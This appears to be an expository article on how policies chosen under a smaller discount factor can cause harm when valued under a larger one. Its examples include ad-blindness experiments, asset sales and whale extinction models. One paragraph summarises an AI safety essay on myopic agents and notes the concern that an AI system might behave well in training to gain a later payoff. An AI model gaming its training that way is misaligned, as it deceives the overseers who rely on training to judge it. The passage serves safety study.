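# When a policy that is optimal under a smaller discount factor does harm under a larger one

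## One decision problem valued with two discount factors

Discounting means counting a reward for less the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare investments whose costs and returns fall in different years. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, use it to define what the program should maximize. The usual method multiplies a reward by a discount factor, a fixed number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value under a factor of 0.9 and about nine tenths under a factor of 0.99. A choice based on the smaller factor may therefore be a bad one under the larger factor, depending on the decision problem. Sometimes both factors lead to the same choice, but the best choice under the smaller factor can also be worse than doing nothing when valued with the larger one.

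### States, policies and values

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving next to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action to each state.

Let r_t be the reward at step t when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The discounted value of the policy is

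V_γ(π, s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + … ],

where γ is the discount factor and E takes the average over the random moves. An agent with factor γ looks for the policy that makes this number as large as possible.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. A discount factor also corresponds to an interest rate, (1−γ)/γ, called the discount rate. One unit invested at that rate grows to 1/γ in one step, which is worth 1 today when discounted by γ.

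| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Discount rate | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 11.1% | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, so the effective horizon is not a cut-off. But a cost many horizons away has almost no effect on the calculation. *Planning or Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why a learning program in charge of machine maintenance settled on never doing any. The bearings usually failed far beyond the program's effective horizon, while the cost of maintenance was immediate. The paper calls this explanation a plausible heuristic, not a proof. Raising γ to 0.999 left the behaviour much the same, so discounting can hardly have been the whole cause.

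Two further quantities describe a policy without any discount factor. Its gain is the long-run average reward per step,

g = lim (1/T) E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} ] as T grows without limit.

Its bias is the total reward above or below that average which comes from starting in state s:

h(s) = E[ (r_0 − g) + (r_1 − g) + (r_2 − g) + … ].

(If the policy moves through its states in a fixed cycle, this sum oscillates, so one takes its average.) The span of the bias is the difference between its values at the best and worst starting states. According to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), bias accounts for "transient reward behavior", so it can distinguish policies with the same gain.

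Take a policy that earns 5 on the first step and 1 on every step after that. Its gain is 1. Its bias is 4 at the start and 0 afterwards, which makes the span 4, and its discounted value from the start is 1/(1−γ) + 4. This is a special case of a general formula that Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace back to the mathematician David Blackwell:

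V_γ(π, s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + a remainder that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Much of the disagreement between a smaller and a larger discount factor arises because the effective horizon multiplies the gain but not the bias. In the example, the steady income of 1 contributes 10 to the value when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, while the early bonus contributes 4 in both cases.

### The agent's factor and the evaluator's factor

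Suppose an agent picks the best policy under its own discount factor γ, and an evaluator then values that policy under a larger factor Γ. Both calculations use the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent understands the world correctly, and both it and the evaluator prefer a larger reward to a smaller one at any single step, so they differ only in how much they discount later rewards.

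Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave the two discount factors their current names in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor is a fixed part of the problem, while the guidance discount factor is a setting of the planning algorithm. Later work such as *POMRL* (2022), on learning to plan across several tasks, kept these terms.

The arrangement is older. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses the name "discount regularization", cites work from 1997 in which Prokhorov and Wunsch gradually raised the factor during learning. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer computed a policy with one factor and valued it with a larger one. Their main example was the video game Tetris, where a completed line counts the same whenever it comes, so the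 natural factor is 1. An approximate planning method cleared about 4,000 lines per game with that factor, and a little over 20,000 with one between 0.84 and 0.88.

Results like that depend on errors in the planner's model of the world or in its calculations. An agent that knows its MDP exactly, and plans in it exactly, gets no such benefit from a smaller discount factor. Jiang and colleagues say that such an agent would use a smaller factor only to save computation, and would get a worse policy as a result.

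Researchers also use two discount factors in ordinary practice, often without saying so. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how researchers train programs on Atari games with a discount factor below 1 and then report the undiscounted score, which amounts to an evaluation factor of 1. Castro asks that papers state both factors. Castro also points out that a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor, so if one algorithm runs with two different factors, it is not clear which resulting policy is "better".

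The model does not determine Γ, so somebody has to choose it for a reason from outside the model. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, simply call one factor correct and describe an agent with the wrong one as impatient. Once Γ is chosen, the value lost to the agent's impatience can be calculated.

### Planning loss and harm

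The planning loss is the value under Γ of the best policy for Γ, minus the value under Γ of the policy the agent chose. It is never negative. The loss can vary with the starting state, and Jiang and colleagues take the largest loss over all states.

An agent must choose between a reward of 1 now, a reward of 2 after ten steps, and no reward. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the agent takes 1 now. With Γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81, so taking 1 now gives a planning loss of 0.81.

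The agent does harm if its policy is worth less under Γ than a default policy, the baseline against which the evaluator measures the outcome. If the default is to take nothing, it is worth 0 and the agent's choice is worth 1, so the agent has done some good, though less than it could have. If instead the reward of 2 arrives by itself after ten steps unless the agent interferes, and the default is to leave things alone, then the default is worth 1.81 and the same action with the same rewards does harm of 0.81. Unlike a planning loss, a charge of harm therefore always depends on a claim about what would or should have happened otherwise.

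Harm is a stronger condition than planning loss. If the default is one of the policies open to the agent, the best policy for Γ is worth at least as much as the default, so the planning loss is at least as large as the harm. A planning loss can occur without harm, as the first version of the story shows. The agent never does harm as measured under γ, because it would have chosen the default if the default were better. Harm under Γ therefore requires the ranking of the agent's policy and the default to change between γ and Γ.

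### The running total of reward differences

When can two policies change places at all? Compare the agent's policy with any rival, from the same starting state. Let d_t be the expected reward of the agent's policy at step t minus that of the rival, and let

D_t = d_0 + d_1 + … + d_t

be the running total of these differences, with no discounting. The discounted difference between the policies is then

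d_0 + γ d_1 + γ² d_2 + … = (1−γ) (D_0 + γ D_1 + γ² D_2 + …).

The proof uses the fact that each difference is the change in the running total, d_t = D_t − D_{t−1}, with D_{−1} = 0. Substituting this into the left-hand side makes each D_t appear twice, with weights γ^t and −γ^{t+1}, which sum to (1−γ)γ^t. Rewards in a finite MDP are bounded, so D_t grows at most linearly in t and both sums converge.

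Dewanto and Gallagher recall that discounting is equivalent to a process that ends after each step with probability 1−γ, with all rewards before the end counting in full. The weight (1−γ)γ^t is the probability that step t is the last, so the formula gives the agent's average lead over the rival when the process ends. The average length of the process is the effective horizon, which increases with the discount factor.

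So if D_t is never negative, the agent's policy is at least as good as the rival under every discount factor, because the agent is level or ahead whenever the process stops. *Ranking investment projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) uses this condition for projects of finite length. One example compares yearly returns of (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) with (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). The second project pays more in three of the five years, but the running totals of the difference are 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1, so the first project is better at every positive rate of interest.

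Suppose the agent's policy is better than the rival under γ and worse under Γ. The running total must then be positive at some step and negative at a later one. It must take both signs, since otherwise one policy would be at least as good under every factor. The negative values also cannot all come first. If they did, there would be a step k with D_t ≤ 0 before it and D_t ≥ 0 from it onwards. Dividing the sum of the terms γ^t D_t by γ^k does not change its sign. The terms before step k then have weight 1/γ^{k−t}, which shrinks as the factor grows, so the negative part moves towards zero. The terms after step k have weight γ^{t−k}, which grows. The whole expression therefore never falls as the factor grows, so if it is positive under γ, it is also positive under Γ, which contradicts the assumption.

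So an agent's impatience does harm, compared with a given rival policy, only if the agent's policy is ahead in total reward at first and behind later. An investment that gives up reward at first and later gains back more can never look good to an impatient agent and bad to a patient evaluator.

The same argument covers the case in which D_t changes sign only once, from positive to negative. The expression then falls steadily as the factor grows, so it crosses zero at a single threshold between γ and Γ. The agent's policy is better below that threshold, and the rival is better above it. In the example with the two rewards, D_t is 1 for the first ten steps and −1 from then on. The threshold solves 2γ¹⁰ = 1, which gives γ = 0.933, or a discount rate of 7.2% per step. If the rival is instead the policy of taking nothing, D_t is 1 at every step, so no evaluator, however patient, finds that the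 agent's policy does harm relative to it.

Economists know the threshold as a rate of return. In 1930, Irving Fisher called the interest rate at which two projects have the same value the "rate of return over cost", and used it to separate the rates at which one project is worth more from those at which the other is. Norstrøm (1972), in *A Sufficient Condition for a Unique Nonnegative Internal Rate of Return*, proved that a large class of projects has only one such break-even rate. Aucamp and Eckardt (1976), in a comment under the same title, found Norstrøm's method appealing because it needs only undiscounted cumulative cash flows. Simerská (2008), in *Remarks on the economic criterion*, states the rule as it applies here, which is that if the cumulative cash flows change sign exactly once, there is a single positive break-even rate.

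The condition on D_t is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. Foster and Mitra compare a project that costs $10 million and returns $5 million after one year and $8 million after two with another that costs $12 million and returns $10 million and then $3 million. The running totals of the difference, in millions, are 2, −3 and 2, so the first project starts ahead, falls behind after one year and is ahead again after two. Yet the discounted difference, 2 − 5γ + 5γ², never falls below 0.75, so the first project is better under every discount factor. It is behind for too short a time to change the ranking when the weights have to fall by the same proportion each year.

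If the weights may fall unevenly, the dip matters. An evaluator who counts the first year almost in full and the second hardly at all calculates a difference of about 2 − 5 = −3 and prefers the second project. Foster and Mitra prove that, for any two projects, all evaluators whose discount factors may vary from one period to the next prefer the first if and only if the running total never goes below zero and is above it at least once. Dietz and Matei (2015), in *Spaces for agreement*, extend this kind of test to risky returns, to find options that every impatient decision-maker would choose, however they discount the future. They apply it to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Large cuts fail the strict test, but after Dietz and Matei exclude what they regard as extreme attitudes to time and risk, nearly all the remaining decision-makers would prefer them.

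The difference in value between two policies can change sign several times as the discount factor rises, so there can be several thresholds, but only finitely many. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. In a finite MDP, the difference is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, so it has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Above the largest of these zeros across all pairs of policies, the ranking no longer changes, and a policy that is optimal there is called Blackwell-optimal.

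### Values as shares of the maximum

Raw values under different discount factors are on different scales. If the top reward in a single step is R, no policy can be worth more than R/(1−Γ), which is 10R under a factor of 0.9, 100R under 0.99 and 1,000R under 0.999. When no reward is negative, every policy is worth at least as much under a larger factor as under a smaller one, because later rewards count for more. A policy's value can therefore rise from 8 to 60 under a larger factor even though the policy has become a worse choice. Tětek and colleagues warn that losses should be measured relative to the maximum, because values for different factors are otherwise "incomparable".

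In the example, the top reward is 2, so the maximum value under Γ = 0.99 is 200, and the planning loss of 0.81 is 0.4% of it. Under Γ = 0.999 the loss rises to 0.98, but the maximum rises to 2,000, so the loss is only 0.05% of it. An agent that earns 1.5 at every step forever, when it could have earned 2, loses 50 under Γ = 0.99 and 500 under Γ = 0.999, which is 25% of the maximum in both cases. As Γ rises, the loss from a single missed reward becomes a smaller share of the maximum, while the loss from a permanent shortfall remains the same share. Multiplying a value by 1−Γ turns it into a weighted average of the reward per step, which approaches the gain as Γ approaches 1.

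A loss that is a small share of the maximum is not necessarily trivial, because the maximum assumes the top reward at every step forever, which few problems offer. Tětek and colleagues also allow a loss to be compared with the most an agent could attain in the particular problem. In the example that is 1.81, and by taking 1 the agent gives up 45% of it. Dividing by either amount does not affect whether there is a loss or harm under a given Γ, because both are positive and the sign stays the same.

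## A benefit now and a larger cost later

In the simplest problem where impatience does harm, an action gives the agent a reward b immediately and a penalty c after n steps. For example, a factory that skips a repair saves money today and pays for a breakdown later. The default policy is to do nothing, which has value 0.

Under γ the action is worth b − γⁿc, so the agent acts when b is greater than γⁿc. The evaluator finds the action harmful when b is less than Γⁿc. Harm therefore occurs exactly when

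γⁿ < b/c < Γⁿ.

The running total of rewards is b until the cost arrives and b − c from then on. An evaluator therefore objects only if the cost exceeds the benefit by enough to outweigh the evaluator's own discounting.

With γ = 0.9, Γ = 0.99, a delay of 20 steps and a benefit of 1, the agent multiplies the cost by 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 and the evaluator multiplies it by 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The action is harmful for any cost c between 1.22 and 8.23. The agent and the evaluator both approve of the action if the cost is below this range and both reject it if the cost is above it.

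At c = 8, the action has a net gain of 0.03 for the agent and a net loss of 5.54 for the evaluator. Doing nothing is the best policy under Γ, so the planning loss is also 5.54. The harm grows with c and is greatest just below the value at which the agent would refuse the action. At c = 8, an agent with a discount factor of 0.902 instead of 0.9 would already refuse, eliminating the loss. At c = 2, the evaluator's loss is only 0.64, but the agent would need a discount factor of about 0.966 to refuse.

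Now suppose the agent can take the action at every step. Each action brings its own cost 20 steps later, so the agent's decisions do not affect one another, and it acts every time. The evaluator loses 5.54 per action over an effective horizon of 100 steps under Γ, for a total loss of 554. The agent values the same policy at +0.27.

The undiscounted total rises to 20 in the first 20 steps, before any costs arrive. It then falls by 7 per step and is below zero three steps later. Even then the agent continues, because the costs already on their way will arrive whatever it does, and it still values one more action at 0.03.

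### How the length of the delay matters

The upper limit of the harmful range divided by the lower limit is (Γ/γ)ⁿ, which grows as the delay gets longer. For the factors used here, this ratio is 1.1ⁿ.

| Delay n | Harmful costs when b = 1 | Upper limit divided by lower limit | Γⁿ − γⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 to 1.11 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.11 to 2.87 | 2.6 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1.22 to 8.23 | 6.7 | 0.70 |
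| 25 | 1.29 to 13.9 | 10.8 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.65 to 194 | 117 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.73 to 37,649 | 13,781 | 0.37 |

The last column, which behaves differently from the others, gives the width of the harmful range when the cost is fixed and the benefit varies. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, then 70% of such offers are harmful at a delay of 20 steps, but only 37% at a delay of 100. The share falls because the evaluator discounts too, so a cost that is far enough away hardly matters under Γ either.

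Adding one step to a delay of n lowers γⁿ by γⁿ(1−γ) and Γⁿ by Γⁿ(1−Γ). The gap between them widens as long as the first decrease is larger, which is when (Γ/γ)ⁿ < (1−γ)/(1−Γ). Here that condition is 1.1ⁿ < 10, which holds up to n = 24, so the gap is widest at a delay of 25 steps.

Whether a longer delay increases the possible harm therefore depends on whether the cost or the benefit is held fixed. For a given cost c, the harm is always less than (Γⁿ − γⁿ)c, which is at most 0.71c with these factors. For a given benefit b, the harm can come close to b((Γ/γ)ⁿ − 1), which grows without limit as the delay increases, but the cost must grow too. With a benefit of 1 and a delay of 100 steps, the harm can reach almost 13,780, but only if the cost is nearly 37,649.

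With a delay of one step, the harmful range is very narrow unless the agent is extremely impatient. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, is about agents with a discount factor of 0. In its example, an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, and it presses if its factor is below 0.1. The essay treats pressing as the desired behavior, even though it lowers the agent's total reward, because refusing means giving up reward now for more later. The concern is that an AI system could make the same kind of trade by behaving well in training for the sake of a later payoff.

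The essay also describes a button that brings a penalty on every step after the thousandth. An agent that cares only about the present step, but does not know which step it is in, refuses to press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, because the penalty would then apply to the present step.

### A random delay

Costs seldom arrive on a known date. Suppose that after the action the cost has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving at each step until it arrives. The average delay is still 20 steps, but the harmful range shrinks to costs between 1.20 and 3.22. At c = 8 the agent now expects a loss of 1.48, so it does nothing.

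The range shrinks because the agent gives early arrivals much more weight, and the cost has a 40% chance of arriving within ten steps. The same effect appears in a smaller example, where an even chance of 10 or 30 steps replaces a certain delay of 20. The agent's weights for 10 and 30 steps are 0.349 and 0.042, which average 0.196, well above the 0.122 for a certain 20. The evaluator's weights fall almost in a straight line over the same period, so the average only rises from 0.818 to 0.822. Uncertainty about when the cost arrives therefore makes the agent more cautious but barely changes the evaluator's view.

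For a chance p of arrival at each step, the average weight on the cost is

E[γᵀ] = pγ / (1 − (1−p)γ) = 1 / (1 + mr),

where T is the delay, m = 1/p is its average and r is the agent's discount rate. The agent therefore acts as long as the cost is below b(1 + mr). With a fixed delay, it acts as long as the cost is below b/γⁿ = b(1 + r)ⁿ. The first formula is simple interest on the benefit, and the second is compound interest. At the agent's rate of 11.1%, twenty steps of simple interest turn 1 into 3.22, while twenty steps of compound interest turn it into 8.23. At the evaluator's rate of 1.0% the results are 1.20 and 1.22.

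This also keeps the upper limit of the harmful range to at most 11 times the lower limit, however long the average delay, because the agent's discount rate is 11 times the evaluator's. With a fixed delay, the ratio between the limits has no such bound.

### A cost that recurs

An action may also bring a cost of k at every step from step n onwards. The discounted total is γⁿk/(1−γ) for the agent and Γⁿk/(1−Γ) for the evaluator. With a benefit of 1 and a delay of 20 steps, the action is harmful for k between 0.012 and 0.82. The upper limit is 67 times the lower one, compared with 6.7 times for a single cost, because the evaluator's effective horizon is ten times as long as the agent's.

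Because the agent's effective horizon is 10 steps, it gives equal weight to a single cost of 8 and a cost of 0.8 per step forever when both begin after 20 steps. It expects to gain 0.03 in either case, but the evaluator's loss is 5.54 with the single cost and 64.4 with the recurring one. Permanently losing an asset has the same effect as a recurring cost, because the owner goes without the asset's income at every later step.

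### Search ads at Google

Google earns money when people click on the ads in its search results. Showing more ads raises revenue at once, but people who see poor ads may learn to ignore ads altogether, which Google researchers called "ads blindness". They measured this delayed cost in the early 2010s, and *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they separated the learning from the immediate effect.

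An ordinary A/B test shows version A to one group of users and version B to another, and compares the results over days or weeks. A longer test gives users time to learn, but the immediate effect of B also drifts over the months, with the season and with other changes to the system, and this drift can easily be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers' first solution was to run each test for about three months and then show both groups the same ads for a period. Any difference between the groups during that period had to come from what they had seen before.

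That method gives no result until the test is over, so they added a second. Each day they drew a fresh group from a large pool of users who normally saw A, and showed that group B for the day. They compared it with the group that had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, and only their histories differed. (Google tracked browser cookies, not people, so "users" is an approximation.)

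Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction of the change depended on the quality of the ads that users had seen or clicked. Good ads made users more willing to click later. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for such effects, and then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years.

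Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017) quotes further details from the full paper. Google introduced one of the mobile cuts over ten weeks, extending it to another tenth of its traffic each week. The click rate per ad rose to as much as about 20% above the rate for users who kept the old number of ads. Part of the rise came at once, because the remaining ads were better, and part came later as users learned. The researchers estimated that the cuts would increase long-term revenue.

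The published numbers do not fully explain that estimate. Half as many ads with 20% more clicks each would bring in only 60% of the old revenue, so something else must have risen by two thirds for Google to break even. Gwern guesses that people searched 50–70% more. A higher average price per click would have the same effect, for instance if Google dropped its cheapest ads. The researchers found no statistically significant learning effect on the number of users or the number of tasks per user. The study is therefore good evidence of a delayed cost, but weaker evidence that the cost exceeded the benefit.

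### How well the model fits

The exponential curves match the random-delay version of the model. Suppose the agent acts at every step, and each action leads to a cost c that has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving at each later step until it arrives. After t steps, the expected cost per step is c(1 − 0.95ᵗ), which rises from zero towards c along an exponential curve. Extra ads fit this pattern if b is the daily revenue they add at first and c is the daily revenue they eventually cost. With that speed of learning and the same two discount factors, showing extra ads would be optimal under the smaller factor but harmful under the larger one if the eventual loss were between 1.20 and 3.22 times the initial gain.

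The fit is not exact, because the later loss is not a fixed amount. Users who have stopped clicking reduce the revenue from every later ad, by an amount that depends on which ads Google shows. Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, modeled this with an MDP. The state is the user's click rate, the reward is the revenue from the current auction, and the ads on display change the click rate in the next round. They proved that the best auction maximizes the usual one-round objective plus a correction for the future effect of the ads. The correction is zero when the auctioneer's discount factor is 0.

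A more important difference is that the agent in the model knows the cost and gives it little weight, whereas Google did not know the cost and so did not necessarily discount the future too heavily. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the researchers write that they had relied on short-term measures of user satisfaction because they "did not have methods to measure the long-term user impact". A company that judges its ads by a three-week test behaves much like an impatient agent, because it ignores whatever happens after the third week. But better measurements can correct that mistake without changing the discount factor.

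A delayed cost can also be smaller than the benefit. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a design like Google's to vary the spacing of ads in the LinkedIn app. More ads brought in more revenue, and the later effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones. If c stays below b, the extra ads do no harm to revenue under any discount factor. However, the experiment had run for only about three months, and most of the long-term effects were still growing.

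A longer experiment at the music service Pandora supports the same conclusion. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have shown. By Gwern's account, the group with the most ads heard 5.0 per hour instead of the usual 3.6. By the end it was listening 2.8% less, but it still heard about 34% more ads in total. If each ad earned the same amount, the drop in listening cancelled only about a tenth of the added revenue. An evaluator who counted only ad revenue would then find no harm at any discount factor, though one who also valued the listening itself might disagree.

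## Using up an asset that cannot be restored

The simplest way to lose an asset for good is to sell it. Suppose an asset pays y per step, starting now, and a buyer offers a single payment of L for it. Keeping the asset is worth y/(1−γ) to the agent, so the agent sells when

L > y/(1−γ), or equivalently γ < 1 − y/L.

With y = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the income at 10, so it sells the asset for 20. Under Γ = 0.99 the income is worth 100, so the sale loses 80. The default policy is to keep the asset, which is also the best policy under Γ, so the harm and the planning loss are both 80.

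The sale puts the agent 19 ahead at first. The lead then falls by 1 at every step, reaching zero at the twentieth payment, and the agent falls further behind with every payment after that. Because the running total changes sign only once, there is a single threshold discount factor.

With these two discount factors, the agent makes a harmful sale at any price between 10 and 100. The harm is greatest when the price is barely above 10, because the agent then gives up an asset worth 100 for little more than 10. The share of value lost also rises with Γ. The sale at 20 loses 80% of the asset's value under Γ = 0.99 and 98% under Γ = 0.999.

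The calculation treats the 20 as a reward that the agent enjoys immediately. If the agent could use the money to buy another asset with the same income, the sale would do no lasting damage. The calculation also leaves out the buyer. Someone with a discount factor above 0.95 would pay 20 and keep the asset going, so only the seller would lose the income. If the buyer wanted the asset for scrap, nobody would receive the income.

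### Running an asset down

Owners can also use up an asset gradually by working it too hard. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, give an example with three states. In the first state, the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 per step, but each time it has a probability of 1/T of moving the agent to a state that gives 0 forever. The other leads to a state that gives 0.5 forever. The first action, which corresponds to heavy use, therefore gives twice the reward for T steps on average, and then nothing.

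An agent that always chooses heavy use has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V, so

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T)).

The careful action is worth 0.5/(1−γ). Heavy use is better when 2(1−γ) > 1 − γ + γ/T, which simplifies to

γ < T/(T+1).

The same threshold follows from a single step. One more step of heavy use brings an extra 0.5 but carries a 1/T chance of losing an income of 0.5 per step from the next step onwards. That income is worth 0.5γ/(1−γ) today. The extra step is worthwhile when the agent's discount rate, (1−γ)/γ, is higher than 1/T, the chance of ruin per step.

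With T = 50, the threshold is 0.980. An agent with γ = 0.95 values heavy use at 14.5 and care at 10, so it uses the asset up. Under Γ = 0.999, heavy use is worth 47.7 and care is worth 500. At each step, heavy use gives the agent an extra 0.5 but carries a 2% chance of losing future income that the agent values at 9.5, an expected loss of 0.19. The evaluator values the same income at 499.5, so the expected loss is about 10.

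This agent does harm for any T between 19 and 999. If heavy use ruins the asset in fewer than 19 steps on average, the agent is careful, as the evaluator would be. If ruin takes more than 999 steps on average, even the evaluator prefers heavy use, because the ruin is too far away. The worst cases are those with T just above 19, where the asset is soon gone and the agent only slightly prefers to use it up.

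The threshold also depends on how much income the agent gives up by being careful. If heavy use pays a and careful use pays b, the agent depletes the asset when its discount rate exceeds b/(a−b) times the chance of ruin. If careful use pays 0.9 instead of 0.5, the threshold is 18% for T = 50, so the agent with γ = 0.95, whose discount rate is 5.3%, preserves the asset.

Zurek and Chen use the example to show how far ahead a planner must look to find the policy with the best long-run average reward. The best policy earns exactly its average reward at every step from every starting state, so the span of its bias is 0, yet the effective horizon must be longer than T. Their theorem therefore adds a second quantity to the span, the longest average time that a policy can spend in states it will eventually leave for good.

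An agent without a model of the problem would need on the order of T trials to see the asset fail even once. Until then, it has no evidence against heavy use. Its behavior may look the same as an impatient agent's, although more data would correct ignorance but not impatience.

### A sole owner who profits from extinction

A stock of fish or whales is an asset that grows if its owner leaves some of it alone but cannot recover once it is gone. Before 1973, economists mostly attributed overfishing to the lack of an owner, because nobody gains by leaving fish for later if anyone may catch them. That year Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, published two papers on what a single owner would do: "Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species" and "The Economics of Overexploitation". Mitchell (1993) describes the argument of both in *The Development of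 the Economics of Fisheries*.

Clark modeled the stock in yearly seasons. The owner catches part of the stock and leaves s animals, which grow to F(s) by the next season. The stock multiplies fastest when it is very small, by a factor of F′(0) per year, and more slowly as it grows. The price p of an animal is constant. The cost of catching one, c(x), falls as the stock x grows, because animals become easier to find, but it falls more slowly at larger stocks. The owner chooses the catches that maximize profit discounted at an interest rate i, so the discount factor is γ = 1/(1+i).

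Clark proved that the owner maximizes profit by driving the species to extinction if two conditions hold:

p > c(0) and 1 + i > F′(0)².

The first condition means that even the last animal is worth catching. Clark assumed a growth rate of 10% per year for blue whales. Since 1.1² = 1.21, extinction is the most profitable policy at any interest rate above 21% if the first condition also holds.

If catching whales cost nothing, an interest rate just above their 10% growth rate would be enough to make selling every whale the most profitable choice. At 15% interest, for example, a whale left in the sea becomes 1.1 whales next year, while the money from selling it becomes 1.15 times as much. But catching whales does cost money, and a larger stock is cheaper to hunt. This gives the owner another reason to leave whales in the sea, so the interest rate has to be about twice the growth rate before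 selling them all is more profitable.

The square comes from this second effect. Let Φ(x) be the total profit from catching a stock of x down to the last animal. An owner who leaves s animals gives up Φ(s) this year and has a stock worth Φ(F(s)) next year. Leaving them pays only if

γ Φ(F(s)) > Φ(s).

The stock grows by a factor of at most F′(0). If every animal brings the same profit, Φ grows by at most the same factor, and extinction is optimal once 1 + i exceeds F′(0). If instead the last few animals bring almost no profit, and the profit per animal rises in proportion to the stock, doubling the stock quadruples the total profit, so Φ can grow by a factor of F′(0)². Clark's assumptions about costs do not allow faster growth. For the whales, F′(0) is 1.1, so at discount rates above 21% the owner catches them all under any such cost function, as long as the last one is worth catching. Below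 10% the owner always leaves some, and between the two rates the outcome depends on the costs.

If the last animals cost more to catch than they bring in, the owner stops hunting before they are gone. Sinn (1982) stresses this point in reply to a model by Smith in which slow growth alone was enough to cause extinction. If harvesting costs rise enough as the stock shrinks, even a species that grows very slowly should survive.

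An owner with a discount factor γ below 0.826 exterminates the whales, while an evaluator with a discount factor Γ above 0.909 would keep some. A made-up example illustrates the loss. A stock has 1,000 animals, each of which is worth 1 and costs nothing to catch. Its growth rate falls linearly from 10% when the stock is tiny to zero at 1,000 animals. An owner with a discount rate of 25% catches them all and earns 1,000. For an evaluator with a rate of 1%, the best policy is to catch 550 at once and then catch the yearly growth of the remaining 450, which is 24.75 animals. That policy is worth 3,025 to the evaluator but 649 to the owner.

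The planning loss is 2,025. Extinction also counts as harm if the default is a permanent modest catch, but not if the default is to leave the whales alone and revenue is the only reward, because uncaught whales bring in no money. An evaluator who values living whales for their own sake would have to add that value to the rewards, and would then disagree with the owner about rewards as well as discounting.

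Mitchell considers Clark's constant price a critical flaw. Harold Hotelling had argued in 1931 that the price of an exhaustible resource must rise at the rate of interest, since owners would otherwise sell everything at once or hold everything back. If the price of whales rose as they became scarcer, an owner would have a reason to keep some. Mitchell adds that extinction would not be optimal at any interest rate if costs rose faster than prices. This objection is weaker than the one about prices, because Clark's model already lets costs rise as the stock falls, and its first condition covers only the case in which they do not rise above the price. A constant price is a reasonable assumption for an owner with a small share of a large market, but much less so for the only seller of a product with no close substitute.

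Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, examined what happens when the benefit is not proportional to the catch, as when a larger catch lowers the price. Extinction can still be optimal if the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, but only from a small initial stock. An owner who starts with a large stock may do better to preserve the species. This supports part of Mitchell's objection but does not fully refute Clark's result.

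A stock can also be so small that patience makes no difference. Some species cannot recover below a minimum number, and Mitchell notes Clark's observation that hunters can cause extinction without killing the last animal, because natural forces may kill those that remain. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that when there is such a minimum, extinction is optimal at every discount rate if the initial stock is small enough. The owner and the evaluator then choose the same policy, so the owner's impatience does no harm.

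Real fisheries may not meet Clark's conditions. In 2007 the University of Washington reported that findings by Hilborn, Grafton and Kompas were contrary to Clark's article. They argued that individual or community harvesting rights can assure fishers that they will benefit when stocks recover. Their argument concerns the incentives of actual fishers and does not affect Clark's theorem, which describes what an owner would do under particular costs, prices and interest rates. The 21% required in the whale example is also high, and Mitchell points out that Clark did not say whether it included inflation.

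### Patience and the time of stopping

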